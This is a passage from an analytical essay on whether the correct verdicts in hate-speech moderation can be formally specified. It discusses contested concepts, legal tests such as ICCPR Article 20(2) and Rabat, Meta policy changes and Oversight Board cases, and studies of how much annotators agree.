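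David Turner made an online game based on Hart's rule against vehicles in the park to illustrate the difficulty of content moderation. Luu analysed the answers of 36,902 players, mostly readers of the technology forum Hacker News, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*. They gave 9,432 different sets of answers, and only 11.7 per cent of players gave the most popular set. The second and third most popular sets differed only in their answer about a broken-down wartime tank that formed part of a memorial, a case similar to Fuller's truck.

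These figures make the disagreement look worse than it is. If a quiz had 25 questions and each player had an independent 92 per cent chance of giving the majority answer to each one, only about 12 per cent of players would give it to all 25. People can therefore agree on most single cases but rarely on the whole set. Still, a specification has to settle every case, and a formal proof covers them all.

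People may be able to find an existing specification for the core of a term like this. For cases that nobody has decided, they have to make the specification by deciding. Shapiro and Roberts describe how speakers can settle a new case one way or the other, let the word have two meanings, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". A machine could check a rule written in the new terms, although other gaps would remain.

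Open texture also undermines the table of verdicts. The table has a row for every string of characters, but the right verdict on a string can depend on circumstances. In 2010 a moderator could have filled in every row containing "chamar". Dalit communities then reclaimed the word, which made some of those entries wrong even though the strings were the same. Adding columns for the author and the date would not have helped, because nobody in 2010 could have known the right verdicts for 2025.

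It seems reasonable for a platform to write a specification only for present usage, then amend it and verify its classifier again whenever usage changes, much as legislatures amend statutes. Its certificates would then need an expiry date, and somebody would have to notice when usage had changed.

### Disagreement

In other cases, everyone has reached a decision, but the decisions differ. Gallie (1956) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some such disputes are endless and yet reasonable. He imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, while others favour swerve or spin. Each team's supporters believe it plays the game best, so they call it the true champions and try to win over everyone else.

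Gallie sets seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. It credits people with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can rank the parts differently without absurdity.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has some appreciation of their criteria.
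6. All sides trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that their competition sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie's last two conditions address the objection that the teams are playing different games, fast bowling and straight bowling, and only imagine that they disagree. Gallie answers that they are playing the same game if they all learned it by imitating the same earlier players. Democracy is a real example. Some people think it consists mainly in voters' power to remove a government, others in equal access to office, and others in constant participation, but all of them can claim that their view comes from the same revolts and reforms. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to medical educators' arguments over "competence" and "professionalism", and takes Gallie to mean that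 sharper definitions or better data will not end them.

Hate speech meets only some of Gallie's conditions. It has several elements, such as the speaker's hostility, the target's vulnerability and the likely effect, and people weigh them differently. But people use the term to condemn, unlike Gallie's concepts, which are terms of praise, and it is hard to name an exemplar that all sides are trying to live up to. Disputes about hate speech may come from underlying concepts, such as equality and free expression, which fit Gallie's conditions better. Gallie also does not prove that people will argue forever about any particular word.

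The kind of disagreement matters more. Suppose two moderators disagree about the drag performer's post, and both are then told who wrote it, who read it and how those readers reacted. If one had taken the performer for an outsider mocking gay men, this information may settle the disagreement, which would mean it was about facts.

If two people keep disagreeing about whether a post is hate speech, they can try replacing that phrase with two terms: "contemptuous" for posts that express contempt, and "wounding" for posts that hurt members of the group who read them. They may find that they both consider the post wounding but not contemptuous, and had been using "hate speech" for two different things. If they still disagree about whether to remove the post, they disagree about what the platform ought to do, which new terms can't settle. The same is true of "mother". Terms such as "genetic mother"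 and "gestational mother" make the word less ambiguous, but a court still has to choose between two women who claim the same baby.

Only the last kind of disagreement would remain if the moderators had full information and used clear language. It is hard to isolate in practice because the information is never complete. Nobody knows exactly how a decade of slurs in public feeds affects the people they target, so the moderators may be unable to tell whether they disagree about those effects or about how much the effects matter.

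People can disagree about a question that has a right answer, as geologists did when their estimates of the Earth's age differed by billions of years. If moral questions also have right answers, *y\** exists and one of the moderators is mistaken. But Gallie points out that scientists share accepted methods for choosing between rival hypotheses, which users of a contested concept lack. An auditor who happened to have the right specification therefore could not show people who disagreed that it was right.

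A more practical objection is that a platform can adopt a disputed rule and prove that its classifier follows it, just as legislatures pass laws that many citizens oppose and courts apply them. People who opposed the rule could still deny that the classifier's decision was correct.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) argues more broadly that optimising an AI system towards any formal statement of values cannot by itself produce robust alignment. Part of the argument is David Hume's observation that facts about what people do never entail what they ought to do. That is true of moderation data, but a platform can add the missing premise, for example that the majority of a trained panel decides, and the verdict then follows. Hume's gap means that someone has to choose and defend that premise, but it does not rule out a specification. Spizzirri also relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that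 human values are many and have no common measure, which is closer to the moderators' problem.

### A theorem about harm

Robin Young has tried to turn the difficulty into mathematics. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system where harm is "defined external to its specifications". A short paper for a conference on AI and ethics, Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, gives the theorem in brief. Let *O* be the truth about whether something is harmful, and *S* the specification's verdict. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about *O* beforehand. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears when they learn *S*. The theorem states that for any external concept with *H*(*O*) > 0,

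*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*).

Young derives this from the externality of *O* and the data processing inequality, a standard result according to which processing data cannot add information about its source. But that result gives only ≤. By definition,

*I*(*O*; *S*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *S*),

where the last term is the uncertainty that remains once *S* is known. The strict inequality therefore holds exactly when some uncertainty remains, which is to say when the specification is incomplete. The word "external" has to supply that, so the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion.

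Being external in the ordinary sense is not enough. Let *O* be whether a whole number drawn at random from 1 to 100 is even. Mathematicians defined "even" long before anyone wrote a program to check it, and *H*(*O*) is one bit, but a program that divides the number by 2 and reports whether there is a remainder removes all the uncertainty. Young treats positive entropy as a sign of ambiguity, although here it comes only from not knowing which number will be drawn.

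Young also proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *S*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A specification that labelled every harmful act harmless and every harmless act harmful would get a perfect score of 1, because reversing its verdicts would recover the correct labels.

If we grant that some uncertainty about harm always remains, then every specification is incomplete, but the theorem does not establish by how much. It would hold equally for a specification that was wrong once in a billion cases and for one that was usually wrong. Young's informal argument, that medicine has not fully defined harm after thousands of years of trying, is more persuasive.

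Doctors, lawyers and engineers all work with imperfect definitions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that an AI model is safe enough, found that the company had not defined "severe harm". The reviewers looked up New York's RAISE Act, which sets its threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people dead or severely injured or more than a billion dollars of property damage, and a British government scale on which severe harm starts at 101 deaths. They settled on more than a billion in economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. An accident that killed 60 people would count under the Act but not necessarily under the reviewers' definition, although the review can be useful even if 100 is not the true threshold.

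Researchers have also formalised part of the concept of harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out two accounts: a decision harms someone if it causes them harm, or if they would have been better off without it. Both can be written as formulas about cause and effect, but the formulas rely on a variable that records whether an outcome is good or bad. Whoever supplies that variable has to make the hardest judgement.

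The reply from law and engineering is a good answer to the claim that an incomplete definition is useless. Hart thought that unclear cases at the edge do not make most laws unclear, according to *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of Pomona College course notes. But imperfect legal definitions work partly because a judge can decide the unclear cases, such as whether a truck on a pedestal counts as a vehicle. A formal specification already determines the result in such cases, even if its writers never considered them.

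Engineers can also often err on the safe side. Young recommends physical limits on a robot's speed and force. These are comparable to a circuit breaker, which trips at a certain current without any definition of harm. If the limit is too low, the robot just works slowly. Moderation has no safe side, because a stricter classifier silences more people who have reclaimed a slur, and a more lenient one exposes more people to abuse.

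### Sorting properties by the obstacle

These distinctions suggest a test for any property that someone wants to certify.

1. Try to write a condition that the people concerned can read and accept. If that works, the property has a specification.
2. If it fails, show competent people a range of cases. If they reach the same verdicts, the obstacle is length or tacit knowledge, and training on examples may overcome it. If they all hesitate over a case, the term is open there and someone has to decide.
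3. If they reach different verdicts, give them the missing facts and separate the meanings of any disputed word. If they now agree, the obstacle was ignorance or ambiguity.
4. If they still differ, they disagree about what ought to be done.

Sorting a list of numbers is easy to specify. The output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy the specification. Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann contrasted the open texture of empirical concepts with the closed texture of mathematical ones, and "ascending" is closed in this sense. Sorting names is slightly harder, since German dictionaries file Ä with A while Swedish ones put it after Z, but people accept either convention once they know which applies.

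A specification can also cover detecting a known illegal image. A program computes a fingerprint of the file and looks it up in a list. To catch cropped or compressed copies, engineers use fingerprints that change only slightly when the image does, and choose how close a match has to be. They can specify all of this because somebody has already judged the image illegal. For a new image, the platform would have to specify what makes an image illegal, and whether it can do so is a separate question.

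El-Mhamdi and colleagues count translation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify. Nobody can write out the rules that turn a French speaker's "it's raining ropes" into "it's pouring". Bilingual people mostly agree on such cases, so the difficulty is that the rules would be very long and rely on tacit knowledge. Translation systems have learned the task from examples instead. Translators sometimes differ because they lack facts. Whether "you're late" becomes *tu* or *vous* in French depends on who is speaking to whom. A smaller set of differences remains even when all the facts are known. Two translators who understand a poem perfectly may still disagree about whether to give up the rhyme or the sense.

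El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare moderation to sentencing an offender, which is hard to specify because judges can disagree about the purpose of punishment. The United States' federal sentencing table fits on one page, with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for criminal history. A machine could easily check a sentence against it, though the table has been only advisory since 2005. But suppose two judges know everything about an offender and agree on what every legal term means. One believes that the punishment should match the wrong, and the other that it should last only as long as it takes to prevent another crime. Their sentences could differ by years, and no further fact would resolve the disagreement.

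## What law and platform rules say hate speech is

Moderators have to keep or remove a post even when they disagree about slurs, so legislatures and platforms write definitions of hate speech. None of these definitions has won general acceptance. According to the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech*, international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and the concept is "still under discussion".

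The UN's working definition of hate speech covers any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. Read literally, that includes the drag performer, who used a pejorative word about themselves because of their sexual orientation. The UN adds that this is not a legal definition and is broader than what international law prohibits.

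### Three legal tests

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, contains the nearest thing to a worldwide legal rule on hate speech. Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit "any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a legal guide, gives the usual definitions. Hatred and hostility both mean "intense and irrational emotions of opprobrium, enmity and detestation" towards a group. Advocacy requires an intention to promote hatred publicly, and incitement means statements that create an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence against the group's members.

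The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires each member state to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite violence or hatred against a group defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. It is meant to make the same behaviour an offence throughout the Union, but it states that full harmonisation of criminal laws is "currently not possible". States may choose to punish only conduct that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order. Suppose someone publishes a calmly worded pamphlet urging readers to hate Roma, and the courts find it neither insulting nor likely to cause disorder. One state could convict the writer while another had no law against the pamphlet, and both would have fully implemented the decision. The decision also explains "hatred" as hatred based on race,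 colour and the other listed grounds, so courts still have to work out what hatred is.

American law uses a different test, which the Supreme Court set out in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969) when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a filmed rally. A state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The test does not depend on whether the speech targets a group or expresses hatred. A state can punish someone for urging an angry crowd to burn down a bank, but not for merely telling readers to despise Muslims.

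A platform that removes only illegal hate speech still has to decide what counts as illegal. Feerst, in *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, points out that courts never rule on most posts, so the company has to guess what a court would decide. The person who wrote a post and the person it attacks will probably guess differently.

### Article 20(2) clause by clause

Of these tests, Article 20(2) has the most parts, which makes it a good one to try to write as a logical condition. Let *x* be a post, *s* the speaker, *a* the audience and *c* the circumstances. The post is incitement if there is a group *g* for which all of the following hold:

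1. *g* is a national, racial or religious group, and *x* is about *g*.
2. *x* expresses hatred of *g*.
3. *s* intends to promote that hatred publicly.
4. *R*(*x*, *s*, *a*, *c*, *g*) ≥ τ, where *R* is how much the post raises the chance that people will soon discriminate against members of *g*, be hostile to them or attack them.

The structure is just four conditions joined by "and". The difficulty lies in evaluating them.

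| Clause | What a machine could read in the text | Facts it would need from outside | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | Names such as "Muslims" or "Poles" | Whom a nickname or coded word refers to | Whether to treat "immigrants" as a national group |
| Attack | Insults, threats, comparisons with vermin | Whether the writer is quoting or joking | Whether the emotion is "irrational" |
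| Intent | An open statement of purpose, if there is one | What the speaker wanted to achieve | How sure one must be before punishing someone |
| Context | Very little | Recent violence, elections, the speaker's standing | How much weight to give each of these |
| Likelihood of harm | Calls to act | Who read the post and what they could do | What counts as harm, and the threshold τ |

The condition is false if any one of its clauses is false, so a program that sees only the text can sometimes clear a post. It could clear the drag performer's post on the first clause, because gay men are not a national, racial or religious group. But it could never establish that a post is incitement, because intent and likelihood depend on facts outside the text. For example, a party leader might publish a sentence to stir up hatred, and a historian might quote the same sentence as evidence against that leader.

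A platform has some of the outside facts, such as how many people have seen a post, but these change. A post with 20 readers in the morning may have 170,000 by the evening, so it could become incitement after the classifier has passed it.

The value judgements, such as whether detesting a particular group is irrational, are harder to supply. The guide also gives hatred and hostility the same meaning, so on a literal reading a speaker can satisfy the fourth clause just by making readers likely to detest the group. Many people would not call that feeling alone harm.

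Some 45 experts adopted the Rabat Plan of Action in Morocco in 2012 to make Article 20 easier to apply. It contains a six-part test for criminal cases, covering context, speaker, intent, content and form, extent, and likelihood. According to Faith4Rights, a statement has to fulfil every part. Only two parts, intent and likelihood, resemble conditions that can be true or false. Intent rules out negligence and recklessness, and likelihood requires a "reasonable probability" that the speech would succeed in inciting action. The other four are mostly topics for a court to consider. A programmer would have to invent the point at which a speaker's status, or the size of an audience, "fulfils" its part of the test.

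The plan's sponsors did not expect anyone to apply it mechanically. OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), from the UN office that organised the workshops, says that what counts as incitement is "contextual" and that an independent judiciary is therefore vital.

Even a perfect forecast of harm would not determine τ. Suppose a post raises the chance of an attack on a local mosque this week from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The risk has tripled, but an attack is still very unlikely. Now suppose a thousand posts each independently add 2 in 10,000. Together they raise the chance to about 18 per cent, but a rule that considers posts one at a time would probably allow all of them.

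In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a decision about two Facebook posts, members of Meta's Oversight Board used the same six Rabat factors but disagreed about whether to count the cumulative effect of hateful posts on a platform. The majority, guided by the factors, counted it. A minority wanted to apply the Rabat test strictly and objected that cumulative harm is "so elastic" that relying on it abandons basic causation.

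### Meta's rules before and after January 2025

Most of Meta's rules leave out likely harm, so moderators can usually apply them without predicting whether anyone will act on a post. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, defines hateful conduct as direct attacks on people, "rather than concepts or institutions", because of protected characteristics such as race, religion, caste, disability and sexual orientation. Tier 1 covers the most serious attacks, such as comparing people to insects, calling them violent criminals, or using slurs against them. Tier 2 includes insults and calls for exclusion.

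Some of these rules are close to being specifications. One of the Tier 2 rules on insults, for instance, amounts to this:

*Remove x if x alleges that a group is mentally ill, the group is defined by a protected characteristic k, and k is not gender or sexual orientation.*

A program could apply this to "Catholics are mentally ill" without knowing anything about the writer, as long as the writer was not quoting or joking.

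Meta added the last part of the rule in January 2025, when it began to allow "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate. Its earlier policy listed "mentally ill" among the forbidden generalisations and made no exception for any protected characteristic. Fortune (2025) reported that the change allowed users to call gay people mentally ill. The exception was still in the policy in late November 2026.

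The statement "Gay people are mentally ill" therefore broke Meta's rules in December 2024 and complied with them a month later. An existing post that said so also became compliant, because Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, regardless of when it was posted. When Dalit communities reclaimed "chamar", the right verdict changed because people had begun to use the word differently, but in this case only Meta's rules changed. A classifier that followed the December rules perfectly would have misclassified that post in January with the same weights.

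Meta changed another verdict by moving a clause. It used to forbid calling immigrants thieves because allegations of lesser crimes were in Tier 1, which protects immigrants. In January 2025 it moved those allegations to Tier 2, which does not. According to the Oversight Board, users may now say that most migrants are thieves, but still not that most are rapists.

Other parts of the policy leave more to the moderator's judgment. Meta introduces many of the lists with "including but not limited to", so a program cannot treat them as complete. It allows people to use slurs about themselves "where the speaker's intention is clear", and makes an exception for satire. The new exception refers only to "gender", although the list of protected characteristics includes sex and gender identity as separate items. A reader has to infer from Meta's stated reason for the exception that it covers transgender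 people.

Meta defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", which no program could check directly. The company keeps a list of slurs for each market, and a program can search for the listed words, but people decide which words go on it. One of the posts in the Board's 2025 decision was a campaign meme by a far-right Polish alliance that used "murzyn", a word for a Black person. Meta had considered the word in 2023 and left it off the Polish list, partly because it judged the word's historical use to be neutral. The Board disagreed about whether the word belonged on the list. Most members thought it was a slur, noting that the main Polish dictionaries now mark it as offensive and that in 2020 the Polish Language Council advised against using it in public. A minority agreed that people may find the word offensive, but wanted better evidence that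 it inherently excludes and intimidates.

### "Less than half of a group"

One of Meta's clauses sets a numerical threshold. Tier 1 does not apply to an attack on less than half of a group, so a user may call some immigrants rapists but not most of them. If *q* is the share of the group that a post accuses, the rule forbids the post when *q* > ½.

The other post in the decision was a German image telling people to stay away because the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". It gave no value for *q*, and people often leave one out. For example, it is normal to say "mosquitoes carry malaria", although most mosquitoes do not carry it.

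Meta left the post up. Its internal guidance, which is not public, tells moderators to allow a post if they can't tell whether it refers to more than half of a group. Most of the Board thought the post clearly accused immigrants in general, since it had no qualifier such as "some". A minority agreed with Meta. The post also included, in small type, the web address of an article titled "Non-German suspects in gang rapes". Meta thought the article did not support reading the post as an attack on most immigrants, while the majority thought its title made the generalisation worse. The Cato Institute later criticised the majority's reading as uncharitable, and took the user to mean that German asylum policy had let in more people who go on to commit sexual crimes.

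The majority recommended reversing the presumption, so that moderators would remove such a post unless it clearly referred to less than half of the group. The change would not affect the verdict on "most immigrants" or "some immigrants", but it would reverse the verdict when there is no quantifier. The Board's policy recommendations, unlike its rulings on individual posts, do not bind Meta. In a June 2025 update to Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024), the company declined to make the change because it would probably restrict legitimate speech and could place an "undue expectation" on users to explain themselves.

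The dispute recurred in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), which concerns an apparently AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor seems to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta took this as a claim about some refugees, while most of the Board took it as a claim about all of them. A minority thought the video was aimed at the councillor's supposed views, not at refugees in general. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video.

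An engineer could quickly close this gap by coding either presumption, although the program would still need to recognise when a post is unclear. Meta and the Board have left it open because each presumption has a drawback. Meta's lets people attack a whole group as long as they avoid words like "all" and "most", and the Board's requires people to qualify what they write about politics.

The 2025 decision also shows that a rule can be clear enough for the law without being precise enough to serve as a formal specification. Under international human rights law, a rule that limits expression must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it must not give enforcers unfettered discretion. The Board applied this test to Meta's rules and found no problem, yet in the same decision the Board and Meta reached opposite conclusions about what one of those rules required. A proof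 that a system follows that rule would have to assume one of the two readings.

### Two definitions of antisemitism

People sometimes dispute the definition itself. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, defines antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". Many governments and universities have adopted it. The definition doesn't specify the perception, so applying it depends largely on the examples published with it. One example is denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination, for instance by claiming that "the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor".

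In 2021 a group of scholars published an alternative, the Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism. It defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews. Under its guidelines, criticism of Israel's founding principles and support for a single state with equal rights for all inhabitants are not in themselves antisemitic.

Suppose a user writes that Israel was a racist project from the start and that one state with equal rights for everyone should replace it. The post closely matches the IHRA example, but under the Jerusalem Declaration it is not antisemitic on its face. Both definitions allow for context. IHRA says its examples could be antisemitic depending on the circumstances, and a supporter of the declaration could still object to the post if its author habitually wrote "Israel" to mean Jews. But as with the German post, a moderator who has only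 the text would start from a different presumption under each definition.

Researchers who test classifiers also have to pick a definition. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets that annotators had labelled using the IHRA definition. The best model scored 0.66 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of antisemitic posts a model finds with the share of posts it flags that are antisemitic. Newer models would probably score higher, but even if a model scored 1, a supporter of the Jerusalem Declaration would count some of its answers as errors.

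Patel and colleagues also removed single steps from their most detailed prompt. Most models' scores seemed, if anything, to improve without the step that told the model to compare the post with the IHRA definition. This may be a quirk of the prompt. It might also mean that the annotators relied on an understanding that the written definition does not fully capture.

### Whether "correct" can mean "follows the rule"

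A platform could reply that this is too strict a standard for a "correct" decision. On its view, a moderation decision is correct if it follows the current policy, just as an offside decision in football is correct if it follows the offside law, whatever people think of that law. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would then be wrong to say that nobody can specify what a correct moderation decision is.

This reply is partly persuasive. Meta could call its removal of the drag performer's post an error without a theory of hate speech, because its own policy allows self-referential slurs. Feerst warns against mistaking "a subjectivity problem for an accuracy problem". People agree on whether a photograph shows a dog or a muffin, so we can measure how accurately a classifier tells them apart, but people do not agree in the same way about hate speech. But measuring decisions against a written policy turns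 part of the subjectivity problem into an accuracy problem.

The platform would first have to say which text is the policy. Meta decided the German case using a presumption in its internal guidance, so the user who reported the post could not have checked the decision against it. The Board also found that Meta had enforced one version of the policy worldwide for many months while publishing it only in American English. Users elsewhere saw an outdated translation by default.

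Publishing everything would fix that, but it would not clarify the unclear clauses. Meta and the Board both believed they were following the rule on "less than half of a group". Since the Board's rulings are binding, one could argue that the correct reading is whatever the Board decides. Correctness would then depend on who makes the final ruling, and nobody could have proved in advance that Meta's decision was correct.

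The more serious problem is that this definition makes every rule correct. If "correct" just meant "follows the current policy", it would be contradictory to say that Meta's policy gives the wrong verdict on "Gay people are mentally ill". Yet critics of the 2025 change say this, and its supporters understand them well enough to disagree. Meta made the exception to leave more room for political and religious debate, which is a reason to think that the old policy removed posts it should have kept. By the proposed definition, all those removals were correct, so Meta could not have explained the change this way.

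The narrower meaning is enough for football because most people who play accept the offside law, or at least don't mind much what it is. Lawyers have a better solution, which is to separate what the law is from what it ought to be. Hart, who wanted this separation, could call a judgment legally correct and still think the law a bad one. The Oversight Board did much the same in a case about two videos concerning transgender people. It upheld Meta's decision to leave them up, but recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy because Meta must frame its rules neutrally. The Advocate reported that Meta was slow to respond and that the word was still there in late November 2026.

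## How far people and models disagree about the same posts

A platform that judges its decisions by its own policy still needs someone to say what the policy requires for each post. In an accuracy audit, that person's labels are the specification. If competent people nearly always chose the same label, their labels could replace a written definition. Researchers have tested how often labels agree by giving the same posts to several people and, more recently, to several AI models.

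### Measuring agreement

Counting how often two people agree can be misleading when most posts are harmless. Suppose two moderators review the same 100 posts and each removes ten, but only five of those posts are the same. They both keep 85 posts and both remove five, so they agree on 90 per cent of the total. But they agree on only a third of the 15 posts that at least one of them removes.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

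κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Here *a* is the share of posts on which two people agree, and *c* is the share on which they would agree if each chose at random, at their own usual rates. The two moderators would both remove 1 per cent of posts by chance and both keep 81 per cent, so *c* is 0.82 and κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for anything worse. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to larger groups, and their values mean roughly the same thing. Klaus Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty does no harm.

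### Agreement among people

For *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues collected German tweets about the refugee crisis by searching for hashtags that people could use as insults. The six researchers labelled 541 tweets themselves, with two people labelling each one. They knew the published definitions of hate speech, but their alpha was only 0.38. They then showed 20 tweets to 56 other people, 25 of whom saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it.

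The definition did affect how people answered. Without it, they called the tweets hate speech 40 per cent of the time but wanted to ban them only 18 per cent of the time. With it, both figures were 33 per cent, and people almost never gave different answers to the two questions. They seem to have accepted Twitter's view that hateful tweets should be banned, without agreeing any better on which tweets were hateful.

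For each tweet, Ross and colleagues compared the share of people in each of the two groups who called it hate speech. These shares had a correlation of 0.895, so the proportion who objected to a given tweet was fairly stable even though people disagreed about individual tweets. With only 20 tweets this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a statement such as "about 40 per cent of readers would call this hateful" can be reliable even when readers disagree too much for a simple label of "hateful" to be.

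Even trained annotators with a full policy disagree. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, hired 36 native or near-native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from one day in 2022. Three people classified each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. The researchers planted known examples in every batch of 2,500 and sent back the whole batch if an annotator missed one. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

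In *MexHat* (2026), a collection of Spanish-language video clips, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.416 across three categories. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) compares two collections of posts for which annotators also marked the words that led to their verdicts. Alpha was 0.42 for HateXplain, which contains 20,000 English posts, and 0.75 for HateBRXplain, which contains Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians.

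| Collection | People per post | Choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about refugees (Ross and colleagues) | 25 or 31 | several questions | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| *MexHat* | 2 | three classes | 0.42 |
| HateXplain | 3 | three classes | 0.42 |
| A day of Twitter (Tonneau and colleagues) | 3, trained | three classes | 0.50 |
| HateBRXplain | 2 experts | offensive or not | 0.75 |

The studies used different measures and different kinds of posts, so small differences in the table mean little. HateBRXplain's high figure shows that people can agree fairly well, but two experts had to decide only whether a comment was offensive. They did not have to separate hate speech from ordinary abuse, which annotators often find difficult. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a reanalysis of HateXplain, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7 per cent of 15,383 posts. In a separate set of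 950 disputed posts, 42.6 per cent had only votes for "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper emphasises this boundary, but each of the other 57 per cent must have had at least one vote for "normal".

When annotators disagree, the final label depends on the rule researchers use to combine their votes. *MexHat* labeled a post "hate speech" whenever either annotator did, to make sure that the collection had enough examples. Applied to the two moderators' votes, that rule would label 15 posts hateful, while a rule requiring both votes would label five. An auditor who saw only the final labels could not tell which rule had produced them.

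Researchers also ask annotators different questions. For *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators relabelled posts from existing English, French and Greek collections, and their labels generally agreed poorly with the originals. The English and French collections seemed to use a narrower definition of hate speech, while the Greek one covered offensive speech in general.

### What annotators believe

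Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that much of the disagreement follows people's beliefs. Random slips would matter less, because errors in both directions would tend to cancel out over many votes. The researchers asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then measured the raters' attitudes. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, for example by saying the writer did not like Black doctors.

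People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated these posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. People who thought hate speech does serious harm gave higher ratings (0.53), and conservatives gave lower ones (−0.44). A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found that racist beliefs and belief in harm were associated with ratings in the same directions. Conservatives were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic, so they were not more tolerant of every kind of post.

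Annotators' race made less difference. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. Their ratings for racism did not differ significantly. A platform that balanced its panel by race alone could therefore still get very different labels depending on its members' beliefs.

Some of this disagreement may be about facts rather than values. The scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, which is a factual question. How much harm hate speech does is also a factual question. Someone who changed their mind about either might also change their ratings. Sap and colleagues asked annotators for their personal opinions, and annotators who had to apply a written policy might rely less on their own beliefs.

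### The agreement ceiling

Disagreement limits how well any classifier can do. Imagine that five people each vote to keep or remove every post in a collection. The following figures are invented: 40 per cent of posts split the annotators 3–2, 30 per cent split them 4–1, and the remaining 30 per cent get a unanimous vote. A classifier can return only one verdict per post, so the best it can do is follow the majority. It then matches a randomly chosen annotator this often:

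0.4 × 3/5 + 0.3 × 4/5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.78.

If an auditor used the majority verdicts as labels, this classifier would be 100 per cent accurate, yet it would differ from a randomly chosen annotator on 22 per cent of posts. A classifier that matched 97 per cent of the majority labels, with its errors spread evenly, would match a randomly chosen annotator about 76 per cent of the time. Better engineering could raise that to at most 78 per cent.

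Still, the classifier would agree with the annotators more often than they agree with each other. Two randomly chosen annotators on this panel give the same verdict 64 per cent of the time. If a platform wants to satisfy as many people as possible, following the majority is a sensible policy.

The 78 per cent is also a little too high, because the classifier's verdicts were chosen to fit these five people's votes. If all five had voted by tossing coins, the same kind of calculation would give 69 per cent, although no verdict could match a sixth person's coin more than half the time. A ceiling calculated this way from a small panel will therefore be too high for people outside the panel.

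All three annotators agreed on 51.3 per cent of the HateXplain posts in the reanalysis. On the rest, at most two of the three chose the same label. Even the best single label for each post would therefore match a randomly chosen annotator of that post at most 84 per cent of the time (0.513 + 0.487 × 2/3).

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues estimated how often annotators would contradict themselves if asked again, removed that noise, and compared a classifier's predictions with each person's stable opinion. The classifier's score for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing would give 0.5. Its predictions were the same, but the original score was calculated as if everyone shared the majority's opinion.

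### A theorem about verifiers

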